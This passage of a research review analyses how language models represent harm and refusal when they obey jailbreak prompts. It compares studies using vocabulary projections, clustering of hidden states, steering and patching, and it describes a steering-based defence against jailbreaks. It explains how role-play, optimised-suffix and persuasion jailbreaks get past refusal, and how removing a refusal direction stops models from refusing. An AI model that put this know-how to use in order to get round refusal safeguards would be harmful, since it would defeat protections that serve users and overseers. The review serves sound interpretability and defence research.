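Shared words occur in 15 of the 21 combinations without a warning or refusal word, but in only 7 of the 24 with one. Perhaps words related to the disguise fill the list's four places and leave no room for words about harm. If so, a list without warning words doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the harm.

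### A control with harmless content

To separate harm from disguise, Zhang and colleagues took 850 role-play jailbreak prompts, kept the role-play, and replaced the harmful content with harmless content. They then ran their detector on the new prompts. The detector compares each prompt with the toxic-concept vector for plain harmful prompts. If that vector tracks harm, the detector should not flag the new prompts.

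| Model | Toxic-concept words for ordinary role-play jailbreaks | Harmless versions on which the toxic concept fired |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | character, persona, caution, disclaimer | 692 of 850 (81%) |
| Vicuna 13B | list, List, lists | 686 of 850 (81%) |
| Vicuna 7B | character, lista, multicol | 79 of 850 (9%) |
| Llama 3 8B | I, Illegal, legality, unethical | 57 of 850 (7%) |
| Llama 2 7B | Sorry, cannot, I, sorry | 23 of 850 (3%) |

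For Vicuna 7B and the two Llama models, the result supports the claim that the model registers the harm, and it is better evidence than any of the word lists. The detector identified ordinary role-play jailbreaks in these models with an accuracy of 0.97 or 0.98, and it flags a prompt only if the toxic concept is active. The concept was therefore active for nearly all the harmful prompts and very few of the harmless ones, even though the harmless ones also used role-play.

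In Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, the signal usually fired whether the content was harmful or not. Zhang and colleagues say that the detector's performance "slightly declined" on these two models, but it was right about only 19 per cent of the prompts, compared with more than 90 per cent in the other three. The "caution" on Mistral 7B's list could therefore come from the role-play alone. This could happen in at least two ways, which the control doesn't distinguish. The model might be registering something like bad intent in the role-play text rather than in the request, for instance because the text tells it to set its rules aside. Or the vector might respond to any prompt that is much longer and stranger than the everyday instructions in the benign baseline.

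The words and the control give conflicting results for two of the five models. Mistral 7B has warning words even though its signal fires regardless of content, while Vicuna 7B has none even though its signal depends heavily on content. The comparison is inexact because the words come from a vector computed on jailbreak prompts, while the control uses the one from plain harmful prompts. A more direct test would subtract the harmless role-play prompts from the harmful ones and read words off that difference. Zhang and colleagues had the prompts for this but report only the detector's counts. They also ran the control on only one of the nine jailbreak types, so it provides little evidence about encoded or indirect prompts, for which the word lists are least informative.

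### Whether "Sorry" is a sign of harm or of refusal

Of the 24 lists with a warning or refusal word, only 7 include a word about danger, illegality or ethics (four from Mistral 7B and three from Llama 3 8B). The other 17 have only words such as "sorry", "unfortunately" and "cannot", which belong to the model's reply and don't describe the request. A model might also write "sorry" because it lacks some information, so the word doesn't imply that the model has recognised harm.

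The distinction matters because models seem to encode harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues argue. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

Some evidence suggests that late layers yield "sorry" simply because the model is about to write it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) studied 17 refusals of harmful requests, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I", and applied the logit lens to the hidden states from which the model was about to produce "sorry". The word was the top prediction in none of the refusals at layer 18, in 14 at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23. The paper cautions that this doesn't identify the point at which the model decides to refuse.

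*JailbreakScope*, by He, Wang and colleagues, identifies the attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer) that contribute most to refusals in Llama 2 7B. The strongest was in layer 21. Its output, translated into words, included "sorry" and "forg", presumably the start of "forgive", on harmful prompts, and "Hi", "Hello" and "welcome" on safe ones.

The words Zhang and colleagues took from layer 22 of the same model are very similar. For translated prompts, the toxic-concept words include "sorry" and "forg". For user-shared prompts, the toxic-concept words include "Hello" and the jailbreak-concept words include "welcome". So in this model, the vectors may largely reflect how the reply will begin.

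The same could be true of "sure" and "yes", which Zhang et al. treat as signs of a jailbreak concept that overrides the toxic one. He et al. trained three kinds of probe to separate harmful from safe prompts and translated the resulting directions into words for Llama 2 7B. In two of the three, "Sure" and "certain" were at the safe end and "cannot" and "I" at the harmful end. A single direction that runs from refusing to agreeing could therefore produce both of Zhang et al.'s lists. The third probe, a linear classifier, was slightly more accurate than the others, at about 99 per cent from the middle layers on. But the words at its harmful end were "sight", "not", "som", "repeating" and "short", so a direction can separate harmful from safe prompts almost perfectly and still make little sense when translated into words.

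Contrary to Zhang and colleagues, He and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks make the model encode harmful requests as safe. Part of their evidence also comes from words, which they read from the hidden states of individual jailbreak prompts at each layer of Llama 2 7B from the sixteenth on. An automatically rephrased prompt gave refusal words through to the last layer. A prompt with an optimised suffix gave both "Sure" and "Sorry", with "Sure" well ahead at the last layer. Prompts of some other types gave "Sure", "Here" and task-related words, but no refusal words at any layer.

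The two groups' observations are mostly compatible. Both found refusal words for optimised suffixes and automated rephrasing, and both found some jailbreaks without refusal words. But if "Sorry" only indicates a coming refusal, it should be weak or absent when the model is about to comply. Its absence then doesn't show that the model has missed the harm, so the words don't favour He and colleagues' conclusion over Zhang and colleagues'.

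"Sorry" is more informative when the model goes on to comply. On Mistral 7B, prompts that combined a template with an optimised suffix succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts, and the toxic-concept words for these prompts were "sure", "Sure", "sorry" and "assured". The model seems to have kept some tendency to refuse, but a stronger tendency to agree outweighed it. This fits the idea that models detect something wrong and comply anyway, though it doesn't show what they detect.

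"Illegal" and "unethical" are harder to dismiss as the start of a reply. They come from the last layer of Llama 3 8B, where the next word should matter most. "I" is probably there because refusals often begin with "I cannot", but a reply is unlikely to begin with "unethical", so its high score suggests that the model has some information about why it should refuse. For role-play prompts, Llama 3 8B also did well in the control with harmless content, and 62 per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded. Of the combinations Zhang and colleagues tested, this one perhaps gives the best evidence that a model registers harm in prompts it often obeys.

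Better ways of translating hidden states into words may not resolve the ambiguity of "Sorry". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which identifies what a model is ready to put into words at a given point. The lens could help with the format of middle layers, but a model that is about to refuse is ready to say "Sorry" whatever its reason. A different choice of prompts would help more. Researchers could compute a vector from harmless requests that a model has to decline, such as predicting tomorrow's share prices, and ordinary requests that it answers. If the top words for that vector were also "Sorry" and "cannot", those words would indicate refusal rather than harm.

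## Evidence from where prompts lie among the hidden states

The word lists don't show whether the vectors represent harm or a coming refusal. Researchers can also compare hidden states directly, without translating them into words. If a model represents the harm in a jailbreak prompt, that prompt's hidden state should resemble those of plain harmful prompts. In several studies from 2024, however, successful jailbreak prompts lay closer to harmless prompts than plain harmful ones did, or scored low on a direction that controls refusal. These results seemed to show that the model represents jailbreak prompts as less harmful, and some researchers drew that conclusion.

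### The 2024 studies

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted the average hidden state on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones in 13 open chat models, at every layer and every template token after the instruction. They then kept the one vector that best controlled refusal. Removing it made the model stop refusing, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. They report that optimised suffixes interfere with how this direction spreads between tokens. But they chose the vector for its effect on refusal, so a model could lose that signal while still recognising the harm.

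Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, conclude that effective jailbreaks reduce a model's perception of harm. They had ChatGPT rewrite each of 352 harmful questions as a harmless one that kept most of the wording, and used the mean difference between the hidden states of the two versions as a harmfulness vector. Matching the wording reduced interference from topic and phrasing compared with random pairs. They then compared this vector with the hidden states of four open models at a template token that marks the end of the user's message. In most of the models, the cosine similarity was clearly lower for successful jailbreak prompts than for the harmful questions asked without a jailbreak.

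However, the size of the reduction didn't match how often a jailbreak succeeded. The largest reductions came from two jailbreaks that mix the harmful request with harmless tasks, yet one of them succeeded in only 33 per cent of attempts on Vicuna 13B. A role-play jailbreak caused a smaller reduction on Qwen1.5 14B but succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts. On MPT 7B the reductions were much smaller, although most of the selected jailbreaks succeeded in more than half of attempts. Ball and colleagues therefore acknowledge that a model may sometimes recognise the harm and still fail to refuse.

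In *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, Lin, He and colleagues (2024) measured how far jailbreak prompts move from the harmful group towards the harmless one. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts of similar length and format, used PCA to reduce the hidden states to two dimensions, and drew a line between the centres of the two groups. The table gives average positions along this line, calculated from the distances they report, with the harmful centre at 0 per cent and the harmless centre at 100. In the last three columns, the first number is for failed jailbreak prompts and the second for successful ones.

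| Model | Plain harmful requests | Optimised suffix | Optimised fluent text | Automated rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6% | 20%, 50% | 17%, 49% | 59%, 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1% | 17%, 53% | 35%, 51% | 55%, 59% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 45%, 48% | 41%, 53% | 61%, 64% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 49%, 52% | 23%, 45% | 57%, 55% |

In the three Llama models, successful prompts lie further towards the harmless group than failed ones, but only about half to two-thirds of the way there. We can't tell from these distances whether the model recognises less harm in the successful prompts. Suppose the line combines two features of equal size, harm and refusal. A prompt that keeps its whole harm signal and loses its whole refusal signal would lie exactly half-way along the line, and so would a prompt that loses half of each.

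A prompt's position on the line also doesn't determine whether a model complies. In all four models, rephrased prompts that failed lie closer to the harmless group than suffix prompts that succeeded. One reason may be that Lin and colleagues count unrelated answers as failures, even though a model that answers a different question isn't refusing.

The results for Gemma 7B are the least informative, because the difference between the harmful and harmless groups accounts for only 8 per cent of the variation in its hidden states. Lin and colleagues attribute the low figure to a lack of explicit safety training, but Arditi and colleagues list Gemma 7B among the models aligned by preference optimisation.

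Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, conclude instead that a jailbreak leaves the model's early judgement of harm intact but breaks the link between that judgement and refusal. They trained simple classifiers to sort hidden states at the last token into normal, plain harmful and jailbreak prompts. By the sixth layer, the classifiers were at least 97 per cent accurate on all ten chat models. When they translated hidden states from the middle layers into words, plain harmful prompts gave mostly negative words, but jailbreak prompts gave a mixture.

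But a classifier with a separate category for jailbreak prompts doesn't show whether the model treats them as harmful, because it may just detect their unusual text. One of the two classifiers was already 97 to 99 per cent accurate after the first layer. At that point, the last token has attended to the rest of the prompt only once, so its hidden state probably contains little more than a summary of the words. Training the classifier only on normal and plain harmful prompts, and then seeing how it classifies jailbreak prompts, would be more informative.

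### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison at two different tokens. They sorted prompts for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B into four groups, according to whether the prompt was harmful and whether the model refused it. For the two groups in which the model behaves as intended, they averaged the hidden states at each layer. They then gave any other hidden state h the score

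s = cos(h, average for refused harmful prompts) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless prompts).

A positive score means h is closer to the refused harmful prompts. For example, cosines of 0.7 and 0.5 would give a score of 0.2.

Harm and refusal go together in both of the averaged groups, so those groups can't show which of the two properties the score reflects. The other two groups can. They consist of harmful prompts that the model accepts and harmless prompts that it refuses, such as a question about the investment strategy known as an options strangle. On average, these groups switched sides between the two tokens:

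| Group | Closer at the end of the instruction to | Closer at the end of the template to |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | refused harmful prompts | accepted harmless prompts |
| Harmless but refused | accepted harmless prompts | refused harmful prompts |

So prompts group mainly by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and mainly by refusal at the end of the template. This pattern appeared in all three models, although in Llama 2 prompts grouped by refusal only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tested the two tokens before the end of the instruction and the template tokens in between. The end of the instruction was the only position where both groups fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model.

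The choice of prompts may explain part of this. The refused harmless prompts and some of the accepted harmless prompts in the average come from XSTest, and their shared style could make their hidden states similar at the end of the instruction. But style alone wouldn't explain why the refused ones move to the other group a few tokens later, since the text of the request is the same.

The result for harmful prompts is less certain. According to the paper's appendix, Zhao and colleagues searched for accepted harmful prompts separately at each position. They found them more easily at the end of the instruction, because the models refuse less often when the template's closing tokens are missing. If the two searches produced different sets, some of the "accepted" prompts at the end of the instruction may be prompts the model refuses in normal use. It would then be unsurprising if they lay near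 other refused prompts.

A second analysis gives each prompt two scores. The harmfulness score is the average of s over all layers at the end of the instruction, and the refusal score is the same average at the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues computed the reference averages for both scores mainly from the same kinds of prompts, so the scores differ mostly in which token they use. In Llama 2, refused harmless prompts had low harmfulness scores. Many accepted harmful prompts had positive harmfulness scores, as one would expect if the model recognised the harm and complied anyway, but some accepted harmful prompts did not.

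Refusal rates fall when the template's closing tokens are removed, which also fits the idea that refusal forms late. However, removing these tokens takes the model out of the format it was trained on, and it may then neither answer nor refuse. When asked without the closing tokens for a tutorial on manipulating people, Llama 2 began an article about magic tricks. A search for refusal phrases counts that response as a failure to refuse.

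The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average harmful and harmless hidden states at the end of the instruction, and the refusal direction is the same difference at the end of the template. In Llama 2, their average cosine similarity is about 0.1. For comparison, hidden states on refused prompts have an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those on accepted prompts −0.14. The low similarity suggests that the two directions represent different things, but a model could also encode one property differently at different tokens. Steering the model with each direction gives Zhao and colleagues stronger evidence for two separate concepts.

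They also computed both directions separately for different categories of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories. The same average for the refusal direction was 0.89. So the end of the instruction seems to preserve more detail about the request, though that detail could be the request's topic rather than the kind of harm.

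*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for 11 categories of refusal and finds that refusals on safety grounds are more similar to one another than to refusals of tasks the model can't do. A refusal direction may therefore carry some information about why the model is refusing, including whether the reason is harm.

### How far position reconciles the findings

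If hidden states at the end of the template mainly reflect refusal, jailbreak prompts that the model will obey should resemble harmless prompts there, because it will obey those too. Zhao and colleagues argue that the earlier studies may have observed only this. Arditi and colleagues used template tokens, as did Ball and colleagues, who call theirs the last instruction token. Lin and colleagues say only that they used the last token of the input text, but they followed an earlier study that, according to Zhao and colleagues, used the end of the template. Lin and colleagues also used the last layer, where hidden states should most reflect the coming reply.

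This explanation doesn't account for everything Ball and colleagues found. They knew that their template token might reflect refusal, so they computed a second harmfulness vector from hidden states averaged over all tokens in each question. The reductions weakened in three of the four models but did not disappear. This only partly tests the explanation, because they seem to have changed only the vector and still compared it with the jailbreak prompts' hidden states at the template token. Also, if the template token showed only whether the model was about to refuse, the score should have dropped sharply for jailbreak prompts that MPT 7B obeyed, but it dropped only a little.

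If a jailbreak prompt looks harmless even at the end of the instruction itself, reading the hidden state at a different position can't support the claim that the model recognised the harm either. Zhao and colleagues computed harmfulness scores only for jailbreak prompts that the models had obeyed, so failed attempts don't inflate the results. The table shows the share of these prompts with a positive score, and the same share for plain harmful prompts that the models accepted. The figures come from tests of the score as a detector, for which they computed the averages from a wider set of harmful prompts.

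| Model | Optimised suffix | Template | Persuasion | Accepted plain harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% | 54.6% |

The two findings are easiest to reconcile for optimised suffixes. Prompts with these suffixes keep a high harmfulness score in all three models, while their refusal scores generally turn negative. This fits Arditi and colleagues' observation that suffixes interfere with the refusal direction, and it means their result is not evidence that the model failed to recognise the harm. But the last token the user wrote is part of a meaningless suffix, which might itself raise the harmfulness score. Adding similar suffixes to harmless requests would show whether it does.

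Template prompts, which insert the request into a prepared text, often a role-play, also score as harmful in both Llama models. These scores could reflect either the request or the template text around it. In Zhang and colleagues' control with harmless role-play, the text alone seemed to activate the toxic concept in Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B, but the concept was rarely active in the two Llama models. This makes it more plausible that the Llama scores reflect the request, although Zhang and colleagues used a different vector and different prompts. In Qwen2, nearly half of the template prompts score as harmless, so the same type of jailbreak may work differently on different models.

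Persuasion prompts fit the 2024 studies' account better. Of the persuasion prompts each model obeyed, Llama 2 scored 58 per cent as harmless, Llama 3 35 per cent and Qwen2 25 per cent. The models may have failed to recognise the harm in these prompts. Alternatively, the prompts may have become less harmful, because persuasion rewrites the request and can make it milder than the original. The model's low score would then be more accurate than the researchers' label. Human ratings of the rewritten prompts could help to distinguish between these explanations.

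The last column shows that a model can miss harm even when the prompt doesn't disguise it. Llama 3 and Qwen2 accepted some plain harmful prompts and scored more than 40 per cent of these as harmless. Such prompts were on the harmful side on average in the clustering experiment, but that average is compatible with a large minority being on the other side.

The exact shares also depend on the cut-off of zero, which Zhao and colleagues chose for simplicity and acknowledge may be wrong. This cut-off misclassifies as harmful 21.5 per cent of the refused harmless prompts in Llama 3, 8.4 per cent in Qwen2 and none in Llama 2. A positive score is therefore weaker evidence of recognition in Llama 3 than in the other two models.

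### A region of their own

A jailbreak prompt need not resemble either harmful or harmless prompts. Suppose a hidden state had three entries, for harm, refusal and disguise. A benign prompt might be at (0, 0, 0), a refused harmful prompt at (1, 3, 0) and an obeyed jailbreak prompt at (1, 0, 1). The jailbreak prompt is closer to the benign prompt (1.4 units) than to the refused one (3.2 units), even though it has the same harm entry as the refused prompt. Its disguise entry differs from both.

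*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pattern in three vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers kept the text of each request openly harmful and added images, which make such models more likely to comply. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, the main direction of variation at the last token separated benign inputs from all harmful ones, whether or not the model refused them. The second direction separated refused inputs from those the model obeyed. Linear probes also separated the three groups almost perfectly in the middle and late layers.

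Wei and colleagues conclude that the model enters a distinct state in which it recognises the harm but doesn't refuse. They point out that many of the harmful replies contain warnings about danger, illegality or ethics. This supports their view, since a model that hadn't recognised the harm would be unlikely to write a warning. However, a keyword search can also pick up stock phrases.

The two directions look much like Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions, but Wei and colleagues found both at the same token. If this also happens in text-only models, the end of the template may retain a harm signal that a larger refusal signal obscures. A single score that runs from refused harmful prompts to accepted harmless ones would then miss the harm signal.

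Distinctive jailbreak text can't explain this third region, because the requests stay the same. The images might explain it, but Wei and colleagues have some evidence against a simple effect of the image. They took five generated images for each harmful request and ranked them by how well they matched its text, so every rank contained the same requests. Better-matched images moved the hidden state further towards the jailbreak group and also led to more compliance. The separation between obeyed and refused inputs therefore seems to track something related to behaviour. That could be little more than whether the model is about to refuse, so the claim that the model recognises harm depends on the first direction. That direction might partly reflect other differences between the harmful and benign inputs, including the openly harmful words in the text.

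In text-only models, there are stronger reasons to suspect the prompts' wording. Ball and colleagues subtracted the hidden state of each plain request from that of its jailbreak version and found that the differences clustered by jailbreak type. These types all succeed often, so a single state of recognising harm and complying wouldn't produce separate clusters. The clusters probably come from the text that each jailbreak adds. Even the optimised suffixes formed a cluster, although each suffix was different and none had a readable meaning.

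The average difference vectors for the jailbreak types mostly had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6, far above what random directions would give. Their shared component could be a common way of getting past the model's safety training. It may also be just the refusal direction with its sign reversed, which is possible for any vector made by subtracting the hidden states of harmful prompts from those of jailbreak prompts.

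In eight models, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*) compared benign prompts with jailbreak prompts, which were mostly role-play and instructions to ignore safety rules. They arranged the hidden states from each layer in a three-way table of prompts, token positions and vector entries, then reduced this to 20 features per prompt. A simple classifier using these features could separate jailbreak from benign prompts from early layers on. The comparison included no plain harmful prompts, so it can't show whether the classifier detects harm, disguise or both. The classifier could also rely partly on prompt length, because the features draw on every token position.

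The hidden states of jailbreak prompts also stood apart from those of other prompts in three base models, which have had no training to refuse, and in a chat model whose refusal mechanism had been removed. These models have no working refusal mechanism for a jailbreak to defeat, so the separation can't come from a state in which recognised harm fails to trigger a refusal. It most likely reflects the unusual text of jailbreak prompts, just as a model would represent a poem differently from a legal contract.

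A better test would hold the jailbreak text fixed and vary the rest of the prompt. If the third region reflects an internal state, prompts with harmful requests that the model obeys should lie inside it, while prompts that it refuses and prompts with harmless requests should lie outside. If all of them lie together, the region reflects the jailbreak text.

Even a region that passed this test would show only that an outside classifier can decode the difference. Interventions are needed to show that the model uses it. Kadali and Papalexakis likewise say that good separation at a layer doesn't mean that the layer causes the jailbreak. The same limit applies to Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness score, which they call the model's "belief".

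## Evidence from changing hidden states

To show that a model uses a harm signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. The usual method is steering, which adds a vector v to the hidden states at one layer while the model runs:

new hidden state = old hidden state + αv.

The number α scales the vector, and a negative α subtracts it. Later layers then use the altered hidden states. If adding a harm vector makes a model treat a request for a pancake recipe as dangerous, something in that vector affects how the model treats requests.

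### What a steering result can prove

Adding a large enough vector to a hidden state can change a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to the concept. Suppose harmless prompts have an average position of 2 along the harm direction, harmful prompts have an average of 7, and no real prompt goes above 10. Adding 5 moves a typical harmless prompt to the harmful average. Adding 40 moves it far outside the range of real prompts, and if the model then refuses, the cause may be the unfamiliar state rather than harm. To guard against this, researchers can keep the added vector about as large as the gap between the two averages and check that a random vector of the same length doesn't have the same effect.

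A vector of moderate size can still represent both harm and the model's readiness to refuse. If the model refuses after a researcher adds such a vector, the vector may have changed how the model judges the request or triggered the refusal directly.

Changing a model's behaviour with a vector also doesn't show what caused the original behaviour. For example, adding a harm vector to the hidden states while a model processes a jailbreak prompt might turn compliance into refusal. This wouldn't show that the model complied because the harm signal was missing. The signal may have been intact but blocked from causing a refusal, and the added vector may have been strong enough to overcome the block.

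### Two directions that both cause refusal

Zhao and colleagues added their harmfulness direction to the hidden states of harmless instructions, one layer at a time, and then did the same with their refusal direction. They used each mean difference at its natural length, so they didn't have to choose α. On Llama 3 8B, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate on these instructions to 94 per cent at its best layer, the ninth, and the refusal direction raised it to 100 per cent at the eleventh. On Qwen2 7B and Llama 2 7B, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

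Adding the gap at its natural length can still produce unnatural hidden states. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap at the end of the instruction but added it to every instruction token. A harmful question and a harmless one may both begin "How do I". Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the model's hidden states for those three words are the same in both questions, so they can't normally reflect any harm that comes later.

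The refusals also don't show that the two directions do different things. The harmfulness direction could cause refusals only through the part of it that lies along the refusal direction. In Llama 2 that part is only about a tenth of its length (the average cosine is about 0.1), which seems to count against this explanation. But Llama 2 is also one of the models in which the harmfulness direction worked less well, as one would expect if only that small part were effective. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that models base refusal on the harm signal but sometimes need more than that signal to refuse.

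### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

To separate the two directions, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which judging a request harmful and refusing it call for opposite words. The prompt describes what the user wants and then asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. In an ordinary chat, "Certainly" would suit compliance and "No" a refusal, but here "No" means that the request is harmless.

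One example is a question about how to kill the lights in a room. When the model is asked whether this request is harmful, the correct answer is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction should change the answer to "Certainly" if that direction makes the model judge the request to be harmful. The answer should stay at "No" when the refusal direction is added, if that direction makes the model more inclined to turn requests down, and it would also stay at "No" if the harmfulness direction were only a weaker version of the refusal direction.

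On Qwen2, the two directions had opposite effects:

| Instruction | Correct answer | Change to the hidden states | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Add the refusal direction | Stays at "No" |
| Harmless | No | Subtract the refusal direction | Shifts to "Certainly" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the harmfulness direction | Shifts to "No" |
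| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract the refusal direction | Stays at "Certainly" |

In the third row, subtracting the refusal direction made the model tend to answer that a harmless request could cause harm. This is probably because weakening refusal made the model readier to say an agreeable word, whatever that word meant in context, and not because it made the request look more dangerous. The harmfulness direction, by contrast, promotes refusal when the user makes an ordinary request and "Certainly" when the question is about harm. So it seems to act on something the model uses to choose its words.

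The experiment adds harm to a harmless request and removes it from a harmful one, which are also the two interventions needed to show recognition in the strong sense. It therefore gives good evidence that these models use the direction when they judge harm, at least when a prompt asks them to.

The comparison between the directions wasn't quite even, because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all tokens, including the template. When they added the refusal direction to the instruction alone, it did almost nothing on Qwen2, which supports their view that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of the instruction. But part of the contrast in the table may come from where they added the vectors. Adding the harmfulness direction to all tokens would help show how much.

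They also had to word the question differently for different models, because these fairly small models sometimes answered the original instruction instead of the question. Two other wordings, one about wrongdoing and one about ethical standards, gave similar results, as did a version for Llama 3.

As a further check, they extracted mean-difference vectors at neighbouring tokens. The vector from the end of the instruction was most effective at turning "No" into "Certainly" in both Qwen2 and Llama 3. This makes it less likely that any large vector would have the same effect, although vectors from different tokens may also differ in length.

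A model's judgement of harm seems to depend on several related directions rather than one. In Qwen2, Zhao and colleagues took requests involving hate, harassment and violence, and subtracted the harmfulness direction for one category of harm at a time. At the best layer, the directions for the same category and for adult content each made the model answer "No" every time. The direction for political campaigning did so in 32 per cent of cases, and the average over all categories was 52 per cent. A vector computed from a mixed set of harmful prompts may therefore capture only part of what the model uses.

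None of these tests used jailbreak prompts. Zhao and colleagues found high harmfulness scores on many jailbreak prompts that models obeyed, and the steering results make it more plausible that those scores reflect information the model can use. A direct test would be to ask the model about a jailbreak prompt it obeys, then subtract the harmfulness direction and see whether the answer changes.

### Steering jailbreak prompts towards refusal

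Zhang and colleagues did intervene on jailbreak prompts. They were building a defence, but their results bear on their claim that a jailbreak concept overrides the toxic one. When their detector flags a prompt, the defence makes two changes, each at the layer chosen for that concept:

- add δₜvₜ, where vₜ is the toxic-concept vector;
- subtract δⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the jailbreak-concept vector.

The sizes come from the prompts used to compute the vectors. For the toxic concept, δₜ is the average position of harmful prompts along vₜ minus that of benign prompts. For the jailbreak concept, δⱼ is the average position of jailbreak prompts along vⱼ minus that of plain harmful prompts. If benign prompts averaged 2 along vₜ and harmful prompts averaged 7, δₜ would be 5, and the defence would add 5 along vₜ.

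These sizes are moderate, but the first change does more than restore a normal state. If a jailbreak prompt keeps its whole harm signal, as Zhang and colleagues believe, it already sits near 7, and the defence moves it to 12, which is a stronger harm signal than a plain harmful prompt would give.

The defence cut the average attack success rate from 61 to 2 per cent. When Zhang and colleagues tested each of its two changes alone, the averages were 12 and 13 per cent. The table shows each model's average across the nine jailbreak types, calculated from their figures.

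| Model | No defence | Both changes | Only subtract the jailbreak concept | Only add the toxic concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 10% | 39% | 30% |
| Vicuna 7B | 69% | 3% | 9% | 13% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64% | 0% | 2% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 0% | 6% | 3% |

The fourth column best supports the override claim. Weakening the jailbreak concept was enough to prevent most jailbreaks. If the model had not detected the harm, it should have kept complying after this change, so the result suggests that a harm signal was still present and took effect once the jailbreak concept was weakened.

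But if the jailbreak-concept vector is mostly a reversed refusal direction, subtracting it mostly adds the refusal direction. That can make a model refuse even harmless requests, so the defence could work without any harm signal in the prompt. Adding the toxic-concept vector has the same problem if that vector also contains some of the refusal direction.

Applying the defence to harmless requests inside jailbreak text would help decide between these explanations. If the model still answered those requests and refused only the harmful ones, the refusals would depend on harm in the request. Zhang and colleagues already had 850 harmless prompts of this kind from their role-play control. They found that the defence lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by less than 2 per cent, but the defence acts only on prompts that the detector flags, so this result is only weak evidence of how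 the vectors affect harmless requests.

The combined effect is also hard to explain by adding up the effects of the two changes. On Mistral 7B, each change alone left the success rate of prompts that gave indirect hints at 100 per cent, but both together brought it to zero. Perhaps the model refuses once the balance between two influences passes a threshold, and neither change was large enough by itself. But two changes that both moved the hidden states along much the same refusal direction could also pass a threshold together.

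Small differences in the table mean little, because each test used about 50 prompts and Zhang and colleagues generated new prompts against each defended model for five of the nine jailbreak types. On optimised suffixes, the full defence did worse than either of its two changes alone. In Mistral 7B, 36 per cent of these prompts succeeded against the full defence and 20 per cent against each change alone.

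### From harm signal to refusal

If models represent harm and refusal separately, some later computation must connect them. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) looked for that computation in 18 pairs of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, ranging from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and the chat model trained from it.

They examined separately what the attention and MLP parts of each layer add to the hidden state. To measure harm, they trained a probe on each part's output. To measure refusal, they used the logit lens to get word probabilities from the hidden state and computed a score equal to

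log (total probability of refusal words ÷ total probability of compliance words).

A rise of about 2.3 means the ratio has grown tenfold. The amount of refusal a part "writes" is the score just after its output is added to the hidden state minus the score just before. Weng and colleagues then compared the average for harmful prompts with the average for harmless ones.

Harm was easier to read from attention outputs than from MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. In all 18 chat models, MLPs added more of the refusal signal than attention did, mostly near the end of the network. Chat training didn't generally make harm easier to read, but it increased the refusal signal from MLPs in every pair of base and chat models.

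These measurements show where the signals can be read, but not whether they are connected. To test this, Weng and colleagues ran a model on matched harmful and harmless prompts and copied attention outputs from the harmful run into the harmless one, a technique called patching. They then repeated the patched run but reset the outputs of selected later MLPs to their original values. If attention affects refusal through those MLPs, the reset should undo the patch's effect on refusal. The table gives the results for 100 harmless prompts with the models' reasoning mode off.

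| Model | Refusals before patching | After patching attention | After also resetting MLPs | Shift in refusal score removed by the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | 24 | 14 | 64% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11 | 39 | 14 | 65% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14 | 58 | 16 | 82% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 29 | 31 | 19% |

In the first three models, much of attention's effect on refusal seems to pass through later MLPs. Patching attention outputs from harmless prompts into harmful ones could also produce compliance. Gemma 4 then complied with 22 of 100 harmful requests, up from 4, and the reset brought this down to 5. The results for Qwen3.5 don't fit the pattern, and the changes in behaviour were small in the models that reasoned before answering.

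As a control, Weng and colleagues reset later attention outputs at the same layers instead of MLP outputs. On 50 new pairs of prompts, resetting MLPs removed between 27 and 83 per cent of the shift in the first three models. Resetting attention removed at most 19 per cent, and in two models it increased the shift. But resetting a randomly chosen set of later MLPs also removed a good part of the effect, so no small group of layers seems solely responsible for refusal.

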